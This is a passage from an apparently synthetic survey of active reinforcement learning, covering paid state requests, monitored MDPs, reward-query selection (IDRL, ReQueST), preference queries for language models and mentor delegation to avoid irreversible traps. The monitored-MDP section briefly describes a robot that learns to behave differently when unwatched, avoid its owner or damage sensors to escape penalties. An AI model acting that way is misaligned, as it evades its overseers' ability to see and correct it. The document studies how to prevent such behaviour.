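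More time doesn't solve this problem. Once the records are accurate, the agent's draws have the same distribution as the true next states, so Q-learning values measuring at exactly c, its price, less than not measuring. A learner without memory undervalues a question about rewards in the same way. If every action has a predictable result, the agent is right to stop measuring. In the doctor example, it would also stop calling, except when exploring at random, although the best policy is to call every second day. Avalos, Bargiacchi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Online Planning in POMDPs with State-Requests* that this happens because the agent bases its decisions on a single supposed state when it needs a history or a belief state.

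### Planning with state requests

Avalos and colleagues study an agent that plans over belief states. It gets free but imperfect observations, and before each action it can pay to learn the exact state. The answer arrives immediately, so the agent can use it to choose that action.

The option to ask later can change what the agent should do now. Suppose a robot can choose among three routes. The first earns 5 points whether or not the robot knows its position. The second earns 10 points if the robot knows its position at two junctions, and the third earns 9 if it knows its position at one; otherwise they earn nothing. A robot that always sees its position should take the second route, and one that never sees it should take the first. A robot that can request its position, but loses 3 points for each request, would earn 10 − 6 = 4 on the second route and 9 − 3 = 6 on the third. It should therefore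 take the third route, which would be the wrong choice for either of the other robots.

Requests also make the search tree grow much faster. AEMS, an existing planner that Avalos and colleagues built on, keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value of each belief state it has reached. It repeatedly extends the search from the belief state that contributes most to the gap between the bounds at the root. When the agent can request the state, each extension also adds a set of branches for every state the oracle might reveal. With 20 possible states, four actions and five observations, an extension adds 420 nodes to the tree instead of 20.

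Most of this growth is duplication. An agent that learns it is in a particular corridor is in the same situation however it got there. The new planner, AEMS-SR, therefore stores each known state once and links every request that could reveal it to that one node. This turns the tree into a graph with loops, so the planner has to add up the probabilities of infinitely many paths, which it does by solving a system of linear equations. Avalos and colleagues proved that the underlying search method gets as close as desired to the best policy if it has enough time.

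They tested the planner on a delivery task in which packages appear in one of several corridors. Each delivery earns 1 point, each request subtracts 0.1, and about three packages appear per episode. Some packages first spend time in a waiting area, so a robot that asks too soon has to ask again. They also tested it on Tag, in which the agent chases a moving target and each request subtracts 1 point. The table gives average returns with one second of computing per decision. POMCP is a widely used planner that, like BAMCP, relies on simulated rollouts.

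| Task | POMCP | AEMS | AEMS-SR | AEMS-SR with updated bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery, 3 corridors | 0.97 | 0.98 | 2.50 | 2.03 |
| Delivery, 5 corridors | 0.95 | 0.96 | 1.45 | 2.21 |
| Delivery, 7 corridors | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 2.16 |
| Tag | −17.47 | −5.35 | −4.50 | −4.53 |

In the delivery task, the two older planners left the room immediately without asking or delivering anything. With seven corridors, AEMS-SR did the same. It delivered packages there only when it also improved its bounds for known states as it planned and kept the improvements for later decisions. With three corridors, this change lowered the return. AEMS-SR needs an accurate model of the environment from the start, while Bellinger and colleagues' agent does not.

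### When looking does harm

These methods penalize the agent for each observation and assume that observing has no other effect. Gao and colleagues drop this assumption, using the example of a phone app that encourages people to exercise. The app can ask a user how committed she feels to being active, but if it asks too often, she becomes less attentive to it and its later suggestions have less effect. I. J. Good's theorem that free evidence never hurts doesn't apply here, because it assumes that observing doesn't change the situation.

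Let u be the hidden state and b the agent's belief about it. Write V₁(u) for the best return from u if the agent has just measured and V₀(u) for the best return if it knows u without having measured. V₀(b) is the best return if it has not measured and has only its belief. The advantage of measuring is then

E_b[V₁(u) − V₀(u)] + (E_b[V₀(u)] − V₀(b))

The first part is the effect of the measurement on the future, which may be negative, and the second is the value of knowing the state for the current decision, which never is. In the doctor example, the answer was worth 2 points to a robot that was 80% sure. If each call annoyed the receptionist enough to lose the robot 1.5 points later, calling would still gain it 0.5 points overall. A robot that was 90% sure would gain only 1 point from the answer, less than the 1.5 it would lose, so it should not call.

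The harm a survey does is unknown at the start, so the app has to learn it along with everything else. Gao and colleagues' algorithm keeps a collection of possible histories of the hidden state and weights each one by how well it fits the data. When the user answers a survey, the algorithm sets the current state in every history to her answer and adjusts the weights. Gao and colleagues tested it on 42 simulated users, each based on data from a participant in the HeartSteps exercise programme. Every day the algorithm decided whether to send a survey and whether to suggest a walk.

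Always asking worked best when surveys did no harm, and the new algorithm did nearly as well. When surveys did some harm, never asking was best in several settings, partly because an agent that never asks doesn't have to learn that surveys are harmful. The new algorithm had a clear advantage when surveys did some harm but the user's commitment also determined whether a suggestion would help. An agent that never asked could guess the user's commitment from their unprompted activity, and it did much worse once the experimenters removed the link between the two.

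Measuring also makes learning easier. In a general POMDP, the experience an agent needs can grow exponentially with the length of the task. Gao and colleagues proved that the option to measure makes polynomial growth possible if there are finitely many states and the reward depends only on what the agent can already see.

### When the agent sees the state by chance

Some actions show the agent its state only some of the time. An invasive medical test may reveal a patient's condition more reliably than a safer one, and a robot may be more likely to recognise where it is after going through the entrance hall than after using a back corridor. *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations* (Ryabchenko and Mou, 2025) gives each action its own probability β(a) of revealing the next state. An agent that buys its observations is a special case, in which each action has a paid version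 with β = 1 and a free version with β = 0. If the courier robot's route to the two doors has a 30% chance of showing it where the doctor is, that chance is worth 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 points.

Between observations the agent learns nothing, so it needs to remember only the last state it saw and the actions it has taken since. When it sees a state, it can choose a whole sequence of actions and follow it until the next observation. Armstrong-Crews and Veloso use this property too, but in Ryabchenko and Mou's setting the agent doesn't know when the sequence will end. The agent can't try every possible sequence, because there are infinitely many. But if rewards and transitions are linear functions of d known features, the value of any sequence is a linear function of 2d features, so the agent can estimate it by regression.

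Over K episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors, their algorithm's regret grows at most as

√(K · d³ / (1 − γ)³)

This matches the known rate for agents that see every state, but an agent may still lose reward by seeing less. The regret compares the agent with the best policy that has the same chances of seeing the state, and that policy may earn far less reward than one that always sees it.

### When the supervisor has to be fetched

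People go out and sensors break, so the agent may have to do something before it can get an answer. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) describes a household robot that gets its rewards from its owner and from sensors around the home. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, the spill still counts against it, even though nobody tells it.

A monitored MDP, or Mon-MDP, combines two processes, the environment and the monitor. The joint state consists of an environment state, such as where the robot and the cups are, and a monitor state, such as whether the owner is in the kitchen. The joint action pairs an environment action with a monitor action, so the robot can wash a cup and call the owner in the same step. The monitor's next state can depend on the full joint state and joint action. For example, walking into the garden is an environment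 action, but it may bring the owner back.

The environment produces a reward r^E at every step. The monitor turns it into a proxy reward, which is either a number or the blank ⊥. The monitor also has a reward of its own, r^M, which is usually a cost and which the agent always sees. The agent should maximise

Σ γ^(t−1) · (r^E_t + r^M_t)

although it sees the proxy in place of r^E. The fixed-price query of active reinforcement learning is the special case in which one monitor action shows the reward immediately.

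Because the monitor's state can last, the agent needs to plan more than one question at a time. Suppose a robot loses 0.6 points when it fetches its owner, who then stays for ten tasks. If it fetches her for one doubtful task, it loses all 0.6 points for a single answer, but if it saves up ten doubtful tasks for her visit, it loses only 0.06 points per answer. The robot may therefore do well to ask her some questions during a visit that will happen anyway, even if none of them would justify fetching her on its own.

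Parisi and colleagues have the agent learn a reward model, a table of the average reward it has seen for each environment state and action. Whenever the agent gets a blank, it uses the entry from this table in its Q-learning update. Recording each blank as zero would be simpler, but it would teach the robot to behave differently when unsupervised. Suppose carrying all the cups at once saves time worth 1 point but usually spills something, which loses 10 points. The robot would learn to make two trips when the owner is watching and one when she isn't. It could also learn to avoid her or damage the sensors, because it would then stop receiving penalties. If the robot instead discarded every step with a blank, it would learn nothing from what it does unsupervised.

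They proved that this method finds an optimal policy under three conditions. The agent must be able to reach every joint state and action from every other, every environment reward must be visible in at least one situation, and the monitor must be truthful, showing either the real reward or a blank. The proof also assumes that the agent explores everything indefinitely, which the usual exploration methods may not do.

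### Exploring without relying on rewards

Optimism fails in Mon-MDPs for the same reason as in active bandits, but an agent that moves around also errs in a particular direction. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) illustrates this with a corridor that has a small coin at the left end and a large one at the right. The agent starts next to the small coin. It can push a button to turn on a monitor that shows what the coins are worth, but using the monitor has a cost. An agent that already knew the coins' values would walk to the large coin without pushing the button.

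An optimistic agent assumes that both coins are worth the maximum, so it keeps taking the small one, which is closer. Visible rewards elsewhere in the corridor don't necessarily help. If every empty cell has a penalty that grows with distance from the large coin, the agent still takes the small coin, because that ends the penalties soonest. A reward model doesn't help either until the agent has seen some coins with the monitor on.

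Parisi and colleagues use a method of exploration that ignores rewards. The agent counts how often it has tried each joint action in each joint state, and takes the least-tried combination g as its goal. If t is the number of steps so far and N(g) is the number of times it has tried g, the agent heads for g whenever

log t / N(g) > β̄

where β̄ is a threshold that the designer sets. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest Q-value. With a threshold of 1, the agent tries to visit every combination about 7 times in its first 1,000 steps and about 14 times in its first million. The number of visits keeps growing, but exploration takes up a shrinking share of the agent's time.

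To find its way to g, the agent learns a successor function:

S_g(s, a) = E[ Σ γ^k · 1(the agent is at g after k steps) ]

The expression 1(…) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The resulting value works like a Q-value for a task in which only reaching g earns a reward, worth 1 point. The agent can always detect whether it has reached g, so it can learn how to get there even if it never observes a real reward. In the corridor, pushing the button is one of the combinations the agent has to try, so it eventually observes both coins.

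The experiments used small gridworlds with large and small coins, some with quicksand, toxic clouds or a current that pushed the agent back, and five kinds of monitor:

- One hid every nonzero reward half the time.
- Another showed the reward on request for 0.2 points.
- A third had a button in one corner and charged 0.2 points for every step it was on.
- With the fourth, the agent could ask several experts, but only one of them, chosen at random, was available at a time.
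- The last showed rewards only after the agent had performed a series of costly actions in the right order, and one mistake sent it back to the beginning.

The method was the only one of six to find the best policy in the vast majority of 100 runs in every environment with every monitor. Optimism was the best method when actions had predictable results and the agent saw all rewards, but failed when half of the nonzero rewards were hidden.

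These results don't show that the agent asks sparingly, because the experimenters scored its learned policy at regular intervals with exploration switched off, which leaves out what it paid for answers while exploring. By the end, the agent was still paying to see rewards although its learned policy was already optimal. It tries all combinations of states and actions equally often, including those whose rewards could not affect its choices, and it needs a separate successor function for each. A grid of 25 cells with five actions, and a monitor with two states and two actions, has 500 combinations, so the agent needs 500 tables with 500 entries each. Parisi and colleagues suggest that an agent that learned a model of the monitor could plan which rewards to see, and so would not have to visit every combination.

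### Rewards that nobody ever sees

The convergence proofs in both papers require every reward to be visible somewhere. If a reward is never visible, the agent can't learn from experience which of several reward functions is the true one. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) calls a Mon-MDP solvable if one policy is optimal under every reward function that fits what the agent could observe, and unsolvable otherwise. In the worst case, a Mon-MDP is hopeless, which means that any policy might be optimal. This happens when the monitor never shows any reward, for example.

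An agent in an unsolvable Mon-MDP needs a rule for handling rewards it can't observe. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Taylor and Bowling, 2025) illustrates its cautious rule with an agent that has gone left many times without finding out what happens there. The agent stops going left because there might be a snake, even though it may be giving up something good.

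Suppose rewards lie between −10 and 10. Going right earns 2 points, and the monitor never shows the reward for going left. An optimistic agent assumes that reward is 10 and goes left forever. If it is really −5, the agent earns 7 points a step less than it would by going right. A cautious agent assumes −10 and goes right, which guarantees 2 points a step but gives up 8 more if the true reward for going left is 10. The cautious agent follows the minimax rule, which chooses the policy with the best worst-case return over the reward functions the agent can't rule out.

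The agent shouldn't apply this rule too soon, because a monitor that has shown nothing may just show rewards rarely. If it showed the reward on 5% of attempts, the agent would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore keep optimism for outcomes the agent can observe, where it leads to efficient exploration, and use pessimism for those it can't. Their algorithm is model-based, so the agent learns how the environment and the monitor behave and uses this to plan. They say earlier algorithms could not take advantage of a monitor whose behaviour was already known. They also proved the first bound on how well an agent performs in a Mon-MDP after a finite amount of experience; earlier proofs covered only the limit of infinite experience. Their algorithm converges to a minimax-optimal policy even when some rewards are never observable.

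The minimax rule is very strict if the agent treats every situation as unrelated to the others. For example, a plant-watering robot with soil sensors in only half of a room would refuse to water a fern in the other half, even after hundreds of rewards for watering identical ferns in the half with sensors. Mohammedalamen and Bowling replace the table of rewards with a neural network, which can generalize to similar cases, and train it only on rewards that the robot has seen. A second network uses the predicted rewards to learn Q-values for joint states and actions.

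The test environment is a 10-by-10 grid with eight plants, each fully dry, partly dry or wet. Watering a dry or partly dry plant earns 1 point, and watering a wet one loses 1. The robot learned nearly optimal policies in some versions that are formally unsolvable for an agent that uses a table. The two simpler approaches, recording blanks as zero and discarding them, could still produce poor policies with neural networks.

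The robot can also generalise too far. If it has seen rewards only for leafy plants, the network may predict that a dry cactus needs water too, and no reward will correct it. To guard against this, Mohammedalamen and Bowling train several reward networks, whose predictions should be similar for familiar plants but may differ for unfamiliar ones. At each update, the k-of-N method draws N reward models and improves the policy's average result under the k models where it does worst. If k equals N, the agent is risk-neutral, and a smaller k makes it more cautious.

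Suppose five networks predict rewards of 1, 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1 for watering a cactus. The average is 0.2, so a neutral robot waters it. A robot with k = 2 averages only the two worst predictions, which gives −0.75, so it doesn't water the cactus. It still waters a dry fern, because all five networks predict a reward close to 1.

In the experiments, this method reduced the harm from overgeneralising, and the robot learned to act cautiously where it could not see its rewards. But the method detects a mistake only if the networks' predictions differ. If all five have learned that anything dry needs water, even the two lowest predictions for the cactus will be close to 1, and the robot will water it.

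## Choosing which question to ask about the reward

The plant-watering robot's five reward networks could all be wrong about the cactus, but a single question about it would correct them. An agent with a reward model trains mostly on the model's predictions, so it needs few answers, but it has to decide what to ask about. Active reward learning is the study of how to choose these questions. Most of its methods use a fixed number of queries and don't charge the agent for each one.

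### Early work on grasps and short clips

In *Active Reward Learning*, Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014) taught a five-fingered robot hand to lift a small cardboard box containing 350 grams of metal. The robot had no camera, and an expert rated some of its grasps between −1,000 and 1,000. The reward model was a Gaussian process, a statistical method that here used the forces at the fingertips to predict a grasp's rating and estimate the uncertainty of that prediction.

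After every 15 grasps, the robot picked the grasp with the best chance of beating the highest rating so far. If the expert had already rated that grasp, the robot asked nothing more in that round. Otherwise it repeated the grasp for the expert if

σ(o) / √β > λ

Here σ(o) is the standard deviation of the predicted rating for outcome o, β is the estimated variance of the noise in the expert's ratings, and λ is a threshold. The rule avoids questions whose answers would mostly reflect the expert's inconsistency. In simulation, raising λ from 1.3 to 1.5 halved the number of queries and worsened performance only moderately.

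The real robot learned a good grasp in all three trials of 150 attempts, with 6, 12 and 27 queries. In the third trial, a thumb joint failed and the robot could no longer repeat its best grasps. It tried new ones, which produced forces unlike any the expert had rated, so it made more queries. Using the reward model from the first trial, the robot also learned to grasp a wooden pestle with no further ratings. Daniel and colleagues compared several selection rules with each other and with rating every attempt, but not with rating grasps chosen at random, so the trials don't show how much the choice of question contributed.

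Christiano and colleagues sampled many pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour and used several reward networks to predict which clip in each pair a person would prefer. The person then judged the pairs on which the predictions varied most. In some tasks, this worked less well than choosing pairs at random. The researchers called the method a crude approximation and wrote that, ideally, the agent would choose queries by their expected value of information.

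The timing of the agent's questions also mattered in their experiments. When an agent playing Pong asked all its questions at the start of training, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. A reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to what people have judged, and an agent's behaviour changes as it learns.

The same problem arises when the oracle is a computer simulation. In *Actively Learning Costly Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Eberhard, Metni and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to modify molecules, a task in which calculating one true reward takes from a few seconds to several minutes. The agent learned from a neural network's predictions of the reward. The researchers ran the true calculation on only a few of the states the agent had recently visited, so the network became more accurate for the kinds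 of molecule the agent was producing at the time.

### Uncertainty that makes no difference

Asking about whatever the agent is least sure of can be worthless. Suppose the household robot is choosing between three plans for the evening. Plan A is to wipe the table with a new spray and put the papers in the drawer. Plan B is the same, except that the papers go on the shelf. Plan C is to leave the table alone and vacuum at midnight. Where the table of rewards lists two possible values, they are equally likely.

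| Activity | Plans | Possible rewards | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the new spray | A and B | −10 or 10 | 10 |
| Vacuuming at midnight | C | −20 or −12 | 4 |
| Papers in the drawer | A | 1 or 5 | 2 |
| Papers on the shelf | B | 2 | 0 |

If the robot first asks about its greatest uncertainty, it asks about the spray. The answer raises or lowers the expected returns of A and B by the same 10 points, so A stays 1 point ahead of B. Even if the owner hates the spray, A and B lose at most 9 points, while C loses at least 12, so the answer can't change the robot's choice. Its next question, about vacuuming, is also useless, because C is the worst plan whatever the answer.

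Only the question about the drawer can help. Without an answer, the robot chooses A and earns an average of 3 points for the papers. With an answer, it chooses A if the drawer is worth 5 and B if it is worth 1, which raises the average to 3.5. The answer is therefore worth 0.5 points, but a robot with two questions would already have used both.

Unlike the corridor rewards in Late Fork, the spray is avoidable, because the robot could choose plan C. But every good plan includes the spray, so the question is useless. To recognise this, the robot has to compare whole policies, not just look at how uncertain each reward is.

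### Questions that separate good policies

Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method, IDRL, that makes this comparison. Let f_π(s) be the expected number of visits to state s under policy π, with later visits discounted. The difference between the returns of two policies is then

G(π) − G(π′) = Σ_s (f_π(s) − f_π′(s)) · r(s)

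If both policies visit a state equally often, its reward is multiplied by zero. The reward for using the spray therefore has no effect on the difference between A and B.

IDRL first needs a set Π of policies that might be best. It repeatedly draws a reward function from the agent's beliefs and finds a good policy for it, as in Thompson sampling. Plan C would never enter the set, because it isn't the best plan under any possible rewards. The method then chooses two policies and a query:

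(π₁, π₂) = argmax over π, π′ in Π of H(Ĝ(π) − Ĝ(π′) | D)

q* = argmax over q of I(Ĝ(π₁) − Ĝ(π₂); (q, ŷ) | D)

Here Ĝ(π) is the agent's belief about the return of π, D is the set of answers so far, and ŷ is the agent's belief about the answer to query q. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and I is information gain, the expected reduction in that uncertainty. IDRL finds the two candidate policies whose difference in return is most uncertain, then selects the query expected to reduce this uncertainty most. If the beliefs follow normal distributions, both steps only require comparing variances.

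In the example, the variance of A's return is 100 + 4 = 104. Asking about the spray would reduce it to 4 but leave the variance of the difference between A and B at 4. Asking about the drawer would reduce the variance of the difference to zero, so IDRL selects that question.

This measure also assigns value to answers that are useful only in combination. In the earlier example, the agent chose between a route with two uncertain steps and a certain reward of 1.6, and one answer alone had no value. The first answer would still reduce the variance of the difference in return from 0.5 to 0.25, and the second would reduce it to zero, so IDRL would count both questions as informative. But it doesn't weigh this reduction against a query cost. It stops after a fixed number of queries or when its results converge, and may ask about differences that are hardly worth resolving.

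Lindner and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot that collects food in a small grid and can move only four steps. Both plausible policies collect the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn, which takes two queries instead of four.

They also tested it on two simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A simulated expert rated clips of movement. The table shows the regret of the learned policy after 20 queries.

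| Selection method | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Most information about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, candidate policies updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

Choosing the query that gave the most information about the reward worked slightly worse than choosing at random. This method spread its queries over the whole corridor, while IDRL's queries started near the robot's starting position and moved further along as the robot learned to travel further. IDRL's reward model was not necessarily more accurate overall, but it was accurate enough in the places that affected the choice of policy.

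IDRL also did better on grids than expected policy divergence, a method from *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function* (Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues, 2015). That method picks the question expected to change the current policy most, but a large change in policy may not increase the return much.

IDRL takes more computing time than simpler methods because it has to keep training candidate policies. The corridor experiments took about 40 hours with IDRL and two or three with the simpler methods. On eight standard simulated-robot tasks with 1,400 comparisons, a neural-network version learned faster on average but took about four times as long to run. It was clearly better on some tasks, but random selection did better on a few, including one with a running robot called HalfCheetah.

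Lindner and colleagues also warn that a reward model trained this way may not transfer well. If the agent later moves to a house where it can reach the pear, it will have learned nothing about the reward for pears.

### Judging behaviour that has not happened

An agent that asks only about what it has already done has to do something dangerous before anyone can tell it not to. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST, which asks its questions before the agent acts. It trains a model of the environment on recorded experience, uses that model to generate imaginary trajectories for a person to judge, and then deploys an agent that plans with the learned rewards.

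The person labels each step of a trajectory as good, neutral or unsafe, and several neural networks learn to predict these labels. A trajectory τ for the person to judge is one that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J(τ) measures how useful the trajectory would be as a question and p(τ) is its probability according to the environment model. A higher λ makes the trajectory more realistic. The value of information would be the ideal choice for J, but it is too hard to compute, so ReQueST generates separate trajectories for four simpler criteria:

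- Maximum uncertainty finds behaviour on which the reward networks disagree most. The person's labels are then likely to change some of their predictions.
- Maximum predicted reward shows what the model considers excellent behaviour. If the person labels it neutral or unsafe, the model has been overrating it, and an agent trained on that model would have sought it out.
- Minimum predicted reward shows what the model considers dangerous. This adds examples of unsafe states, which are rare in ordinary behaviour.
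- Maximum novelty finds behaviour unlike anything the person has already labelled. This helps early on, when disagreement between the networks is a poor guide to what they don't know.

Searching for high predicted rewards can reveal mistakes that searching for disagreement between networks misses. For example, every network might wrongly predict a high reward for watering a cactus.

In a two-dimensional navigation test, the agent had to reach a goal near the lower left of a map and avoid a trap near the upper right. During training it started at the lower left, far from the trap, but in the final test it started at the upper right and had to go around the trap. Two comparison methods used only questions about the agent's actual behaviour during training. They didn't learn to recognise any unsafe states, and their agents crashed into the trap 75% of the time. ReQueST learned to classify all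 unsafe states correctly, and its agent never entered the trap.

The first trajectories with high predicted reward went to the upper right corner of the map, well past the goal. A few demonstrations had shown the agent moving up and to the right towards the goal, so the model predicted even higher reward further in that direction. The simulated user labelled these states neutral, which corrected the mistake. Later, the high-reward queries clustered around the goal, the low-reward queries around the trap, and the uncertain queries along the edges of both.

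This test strongly favoured ReQueST. Reddy and colleagues programmed in the rules of movement instead of learning them, and each query could place the agent anywhere on the map. They also deliberately made training and test conditions different. When they tested the learned reward models in the training environment, ReQueST did no better than asking about real behaviour, and in some cases did worse.

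Car Racing is a harder test because the agent sees only images and has to learn how the environment works. The car earns points for driving onto new stretches of road and loses points for leaving the road. ReQueST again did better than both comparison methods, although training and testing started the same way. The other methods' questions were repetitive and rarely showed the car off the road. ReQueST also clearly beat random trajectories from the same environment model, whereas in navigation its advantage over random map positions was faster learning.

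The most useful criterion depended on the task. In Car Racing, removing minimum predicted reward hurt performance most. In navigation, removing maximum uncertainty hurt performance, but removing any one of the others did not. The tasks also differed in how realistic the queries should be. Navigation required queries the agent could not have reached in one step, while Car Racing worked best when the model predicted that each imagined state would follow from the previous one.

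ReQueST therefore needs a model that can generate starting states and predict what follows each action, in enough detail for a person to understand the result. In Car Racing, the trajectories were incomprehensible until Reddy and colleagues started them from real images. The training data for the Car Racing model came from exploration without a user, during which the agent may visit unsafe states. Reddy and colleagues suggest using safe demonstrations and records of past failures instead, and point out that one model can serve many tasks. All their users were simulated and gave labels from a known reward function, so the experiments don't show how well people would judge imaginary driving.

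### Choosing which records to label

*Which Rewards Matter?* (Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) starts with a fixed set of recorded states, actions and next states, but no rewards. A selection method chooses a limited number of states, and the learner receives the true rewards there. The learner assumes that all other rewards are zero, or the lowest possible value, and uses Q-learning to find a policy without training a reward model.

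They compared three simple ways to choose the states. The first samples states in proportion to how often they appear in the records. The second chooses uniformly at random. The third, guided sampling, starts with commonly visited states and gradually shifts to states that lead to the one with the highest estimated value. The table shows average returns over 100 runs.

| Environment | States labelled | Guided | Often visited | Random |
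|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 30% | 12.8 | 11.8 | 10.3 |
| CliffWalk | 30% | −370.0 | −462.5 | −1,274.6 |
| TwoRooms | 30% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| TwoRooms | 70% | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Random selection performed best in TwoRooms at all five label limits tested. The agent must pass through a bottleneck between two parts of the environment, and a method guided by the records tends to overlook states that rarely appear in them. Random selection performed very badly in CliffWalk. The best method there at the 30% limit was to label states often visited by the policy learned so far, which scored −93.0.

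Chaudhari and colleagues also trained selection methods by measuring the true returns of the policies they produced. Testing every way to label 25 of 50 states would take more than 100 trillion evaluations. Adding one state at a time, always the one that raises the return most, takes 950 evaluations and came close to the best possible result. But each evaluation requires someone to measure how well a complete policy performs, which is another form of feedback that the label limit doesn't include.

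The best sets of labels included states on the routes to high rewards and, where actions had unpredictable results, states from which the agent could get back to those routes. They also included dangerous states early on. These choices partly reflect what the learner assumes about rewards it can't see. If it treats them as zero, it has no reason to seek an unlabelled goal or avoid an unlabelled trap. A learner with a reward model might already predict both correctly and need other labels more.

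### Asking when progress stalls

In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muraleedharan and Anamika (2025) propose a much simpler approach called SPARQ. The agent asks for help when its performance falls by more than a set amount, or when it hasn't improved for a set number of steps. After each question it must wait before asking again, and it stops asking when its budget runs out. The oracle supplies a corrective action for the current state, so SPARQ chooses when to ask but doesn't compare possible questions.

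They tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a cube:

| Method | Success rate | Queries per success | Return after query costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 61% | 0 | 91.1 |
| Ask at random | 100% | 0.63 | 196.6 |
| SPARQ | 100% | 0.66 | 192.4 |
| Always ask | 100% | 1.33 | 198.4 |

SPARQ used half as many queries as always asking, but asking at random used slightly fewer than SPARQ and gave a higher return. With an assumed penalty of 0.05 per query, always asking gave the highest return. Muraleedharan and Anamika think random questions worked well because the task is simple, in that the robot sees only the cube's two coordinates and gets a reward for moving closer. They argue that SPARQ spreads its questions more evenly and would be more useful in harder tasks, but they haven't tested this.

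A lack of progress is also an ambiguous signal, because an agent that has mastered its task stops improving too. SPARQ continued to ask some questions after that point. Muraleedharan and Anamika suggest switching off queries once the success rate is high enough.

### Preference queries for language models

Developers often train language models on comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats the choice of comparisons as a problem of experimental design. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features of an answer, and the probability of preferring one answer follows the same exponential formula as for Freedman and colleagues' teachers. With a single feature, the information that a comparison gives about its weight is

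p(1 − p) · d²

where p is the probability that the person prefers the first answer and d is the difference between the answers in that feature.

The first factor is largest when p is one half, so it favours pairs whose outcome is uncertain. But two nearly identical answers also have a p close to one half, and comparing them reveals almost nothing. The best question therefore lies between the most even comparison and the most one-sided. If the weight is 1, a difference of 0.1 gives about 0.002 units of information, a difference of 2 gives 0.42, and a difference of 6 gives only 0.09, because the outcome is then almost certain.

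To calculate p, the learner needs the weight it is trying to find, so it uses its current estimate. Language models add another difficulty, because a deep network's reward is not a simple weighted sum. According to the review, methods based on this calculation therefore often use local approximations, whose quality researchers have not fully studied.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active and random selection in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. In the paper's online version, the model being trained writes several new answers to each prompt, and an automated judge compares some of them. The active method first chose the prompts on which the model was most uncertain, then chose the pairs of answers to those prompts for which the model's implied rewards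 were furthest apart.

Oh and colleagues compared active and random selection, allowing each the same number of labels. They tested four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions. Active selection did not consistently increase how often the trained model's answers beat the original model's. With a strong reward model as judge, a 1.7-billion-parameter model won about 50–60% of comparisons under either method. Active selection also took about 20 times as long for each round of queries and training. Oh and colleagues suggest that a model's own varied answers already provide informative pairs, so choosing among them at random is good enough.

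In the experiments, one advantage of active selection was that it prevented some training runs from going badly wrong. With a judge designed for safety, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.55 percentage points on general ability tests after random selection, but gained 0.06 after active selection. The average loss came from a few runs that collapsed. Stronger models showed much smaller differences. The win rate alone could be misleading, because with a weak judge some models won more than 90% of comparisons while their general ability fell by over 10 points.

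The study covers only one active method and no very large models, and another selection rule might do better. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) presents two new methods for choosing which answers to compare. It reports that they consistently outperformed earlier rules and standard methods for dueling bandits, where each answer reveals only which of two arms is better. The improvement appeared both in reward models and in language models trained on the resulting comparisons.

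## Asking a mentor before an irreversible mistake

Most of the agents described so far can make up for a mistake. A robot that throws away a tax form loses 20 points but can earn them back on later evenings. Suppose its owner gives it a shredder and a box of old papers, one of which is the only signed copy of a will. If the robot shreds the will, nothing it does later can restore it.

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, calls a state a trap if an agent that enters it can never make up the loss. In one of her environments, action a gives a reward of 1 at every step, while action b leads to a state where the reward is always 0. In another, the two actions are swapped. The environments look the same until the agent acts, so no algorithm can do well in both.

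Most theories of reinforcement learning rule such cases out. Some assume that the agent returns to its starting state after every episode, or that it can always get from any state to any other. Others compare the agent only with the best it could do from its current state, so an agent in a trap counts as doing well because every action there is equally bad. Kosoy points out that algorithms with guarantees of this kind eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore by trying everything.

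A small risk per step becomes a large one over many steps. An agent with a 99.9% chance of surviving each step has about a 0.005% chance (0.999^10,000) of surviving 10,000 steps. To have a 99% chance of surviving that long, it must keep its average risk per step to about one in a million. An ordinary regret guarantee doesn't ensure this, because it only requires the average loss per step to approach zero. An agent that makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 steps and 1,000 in a million meets that requirement, although any one of those mistakes might be fatal.

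The agent therefore needs a way to learn about traps without entering them. The methods in this section let it hand control to a mentor for a step.

### Delegating actions that might be traps

In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent chooses at each step whether to act itself or delegate to a mentor, whom Kosoy calls the advisor. If it delegates, it sees what the mentor did and what happened next. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the environment works and how the mentor behaves in it.

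The algorithm extends posterior sampling, a form of Thompson sampling in which the agent draws a new hypothesis only once per time interval. Before each action, the agent checks whether any hypothesis it still considers possible implies that the mentor would never take that action. If one does, the agent delegates to the mentor. It also discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η.

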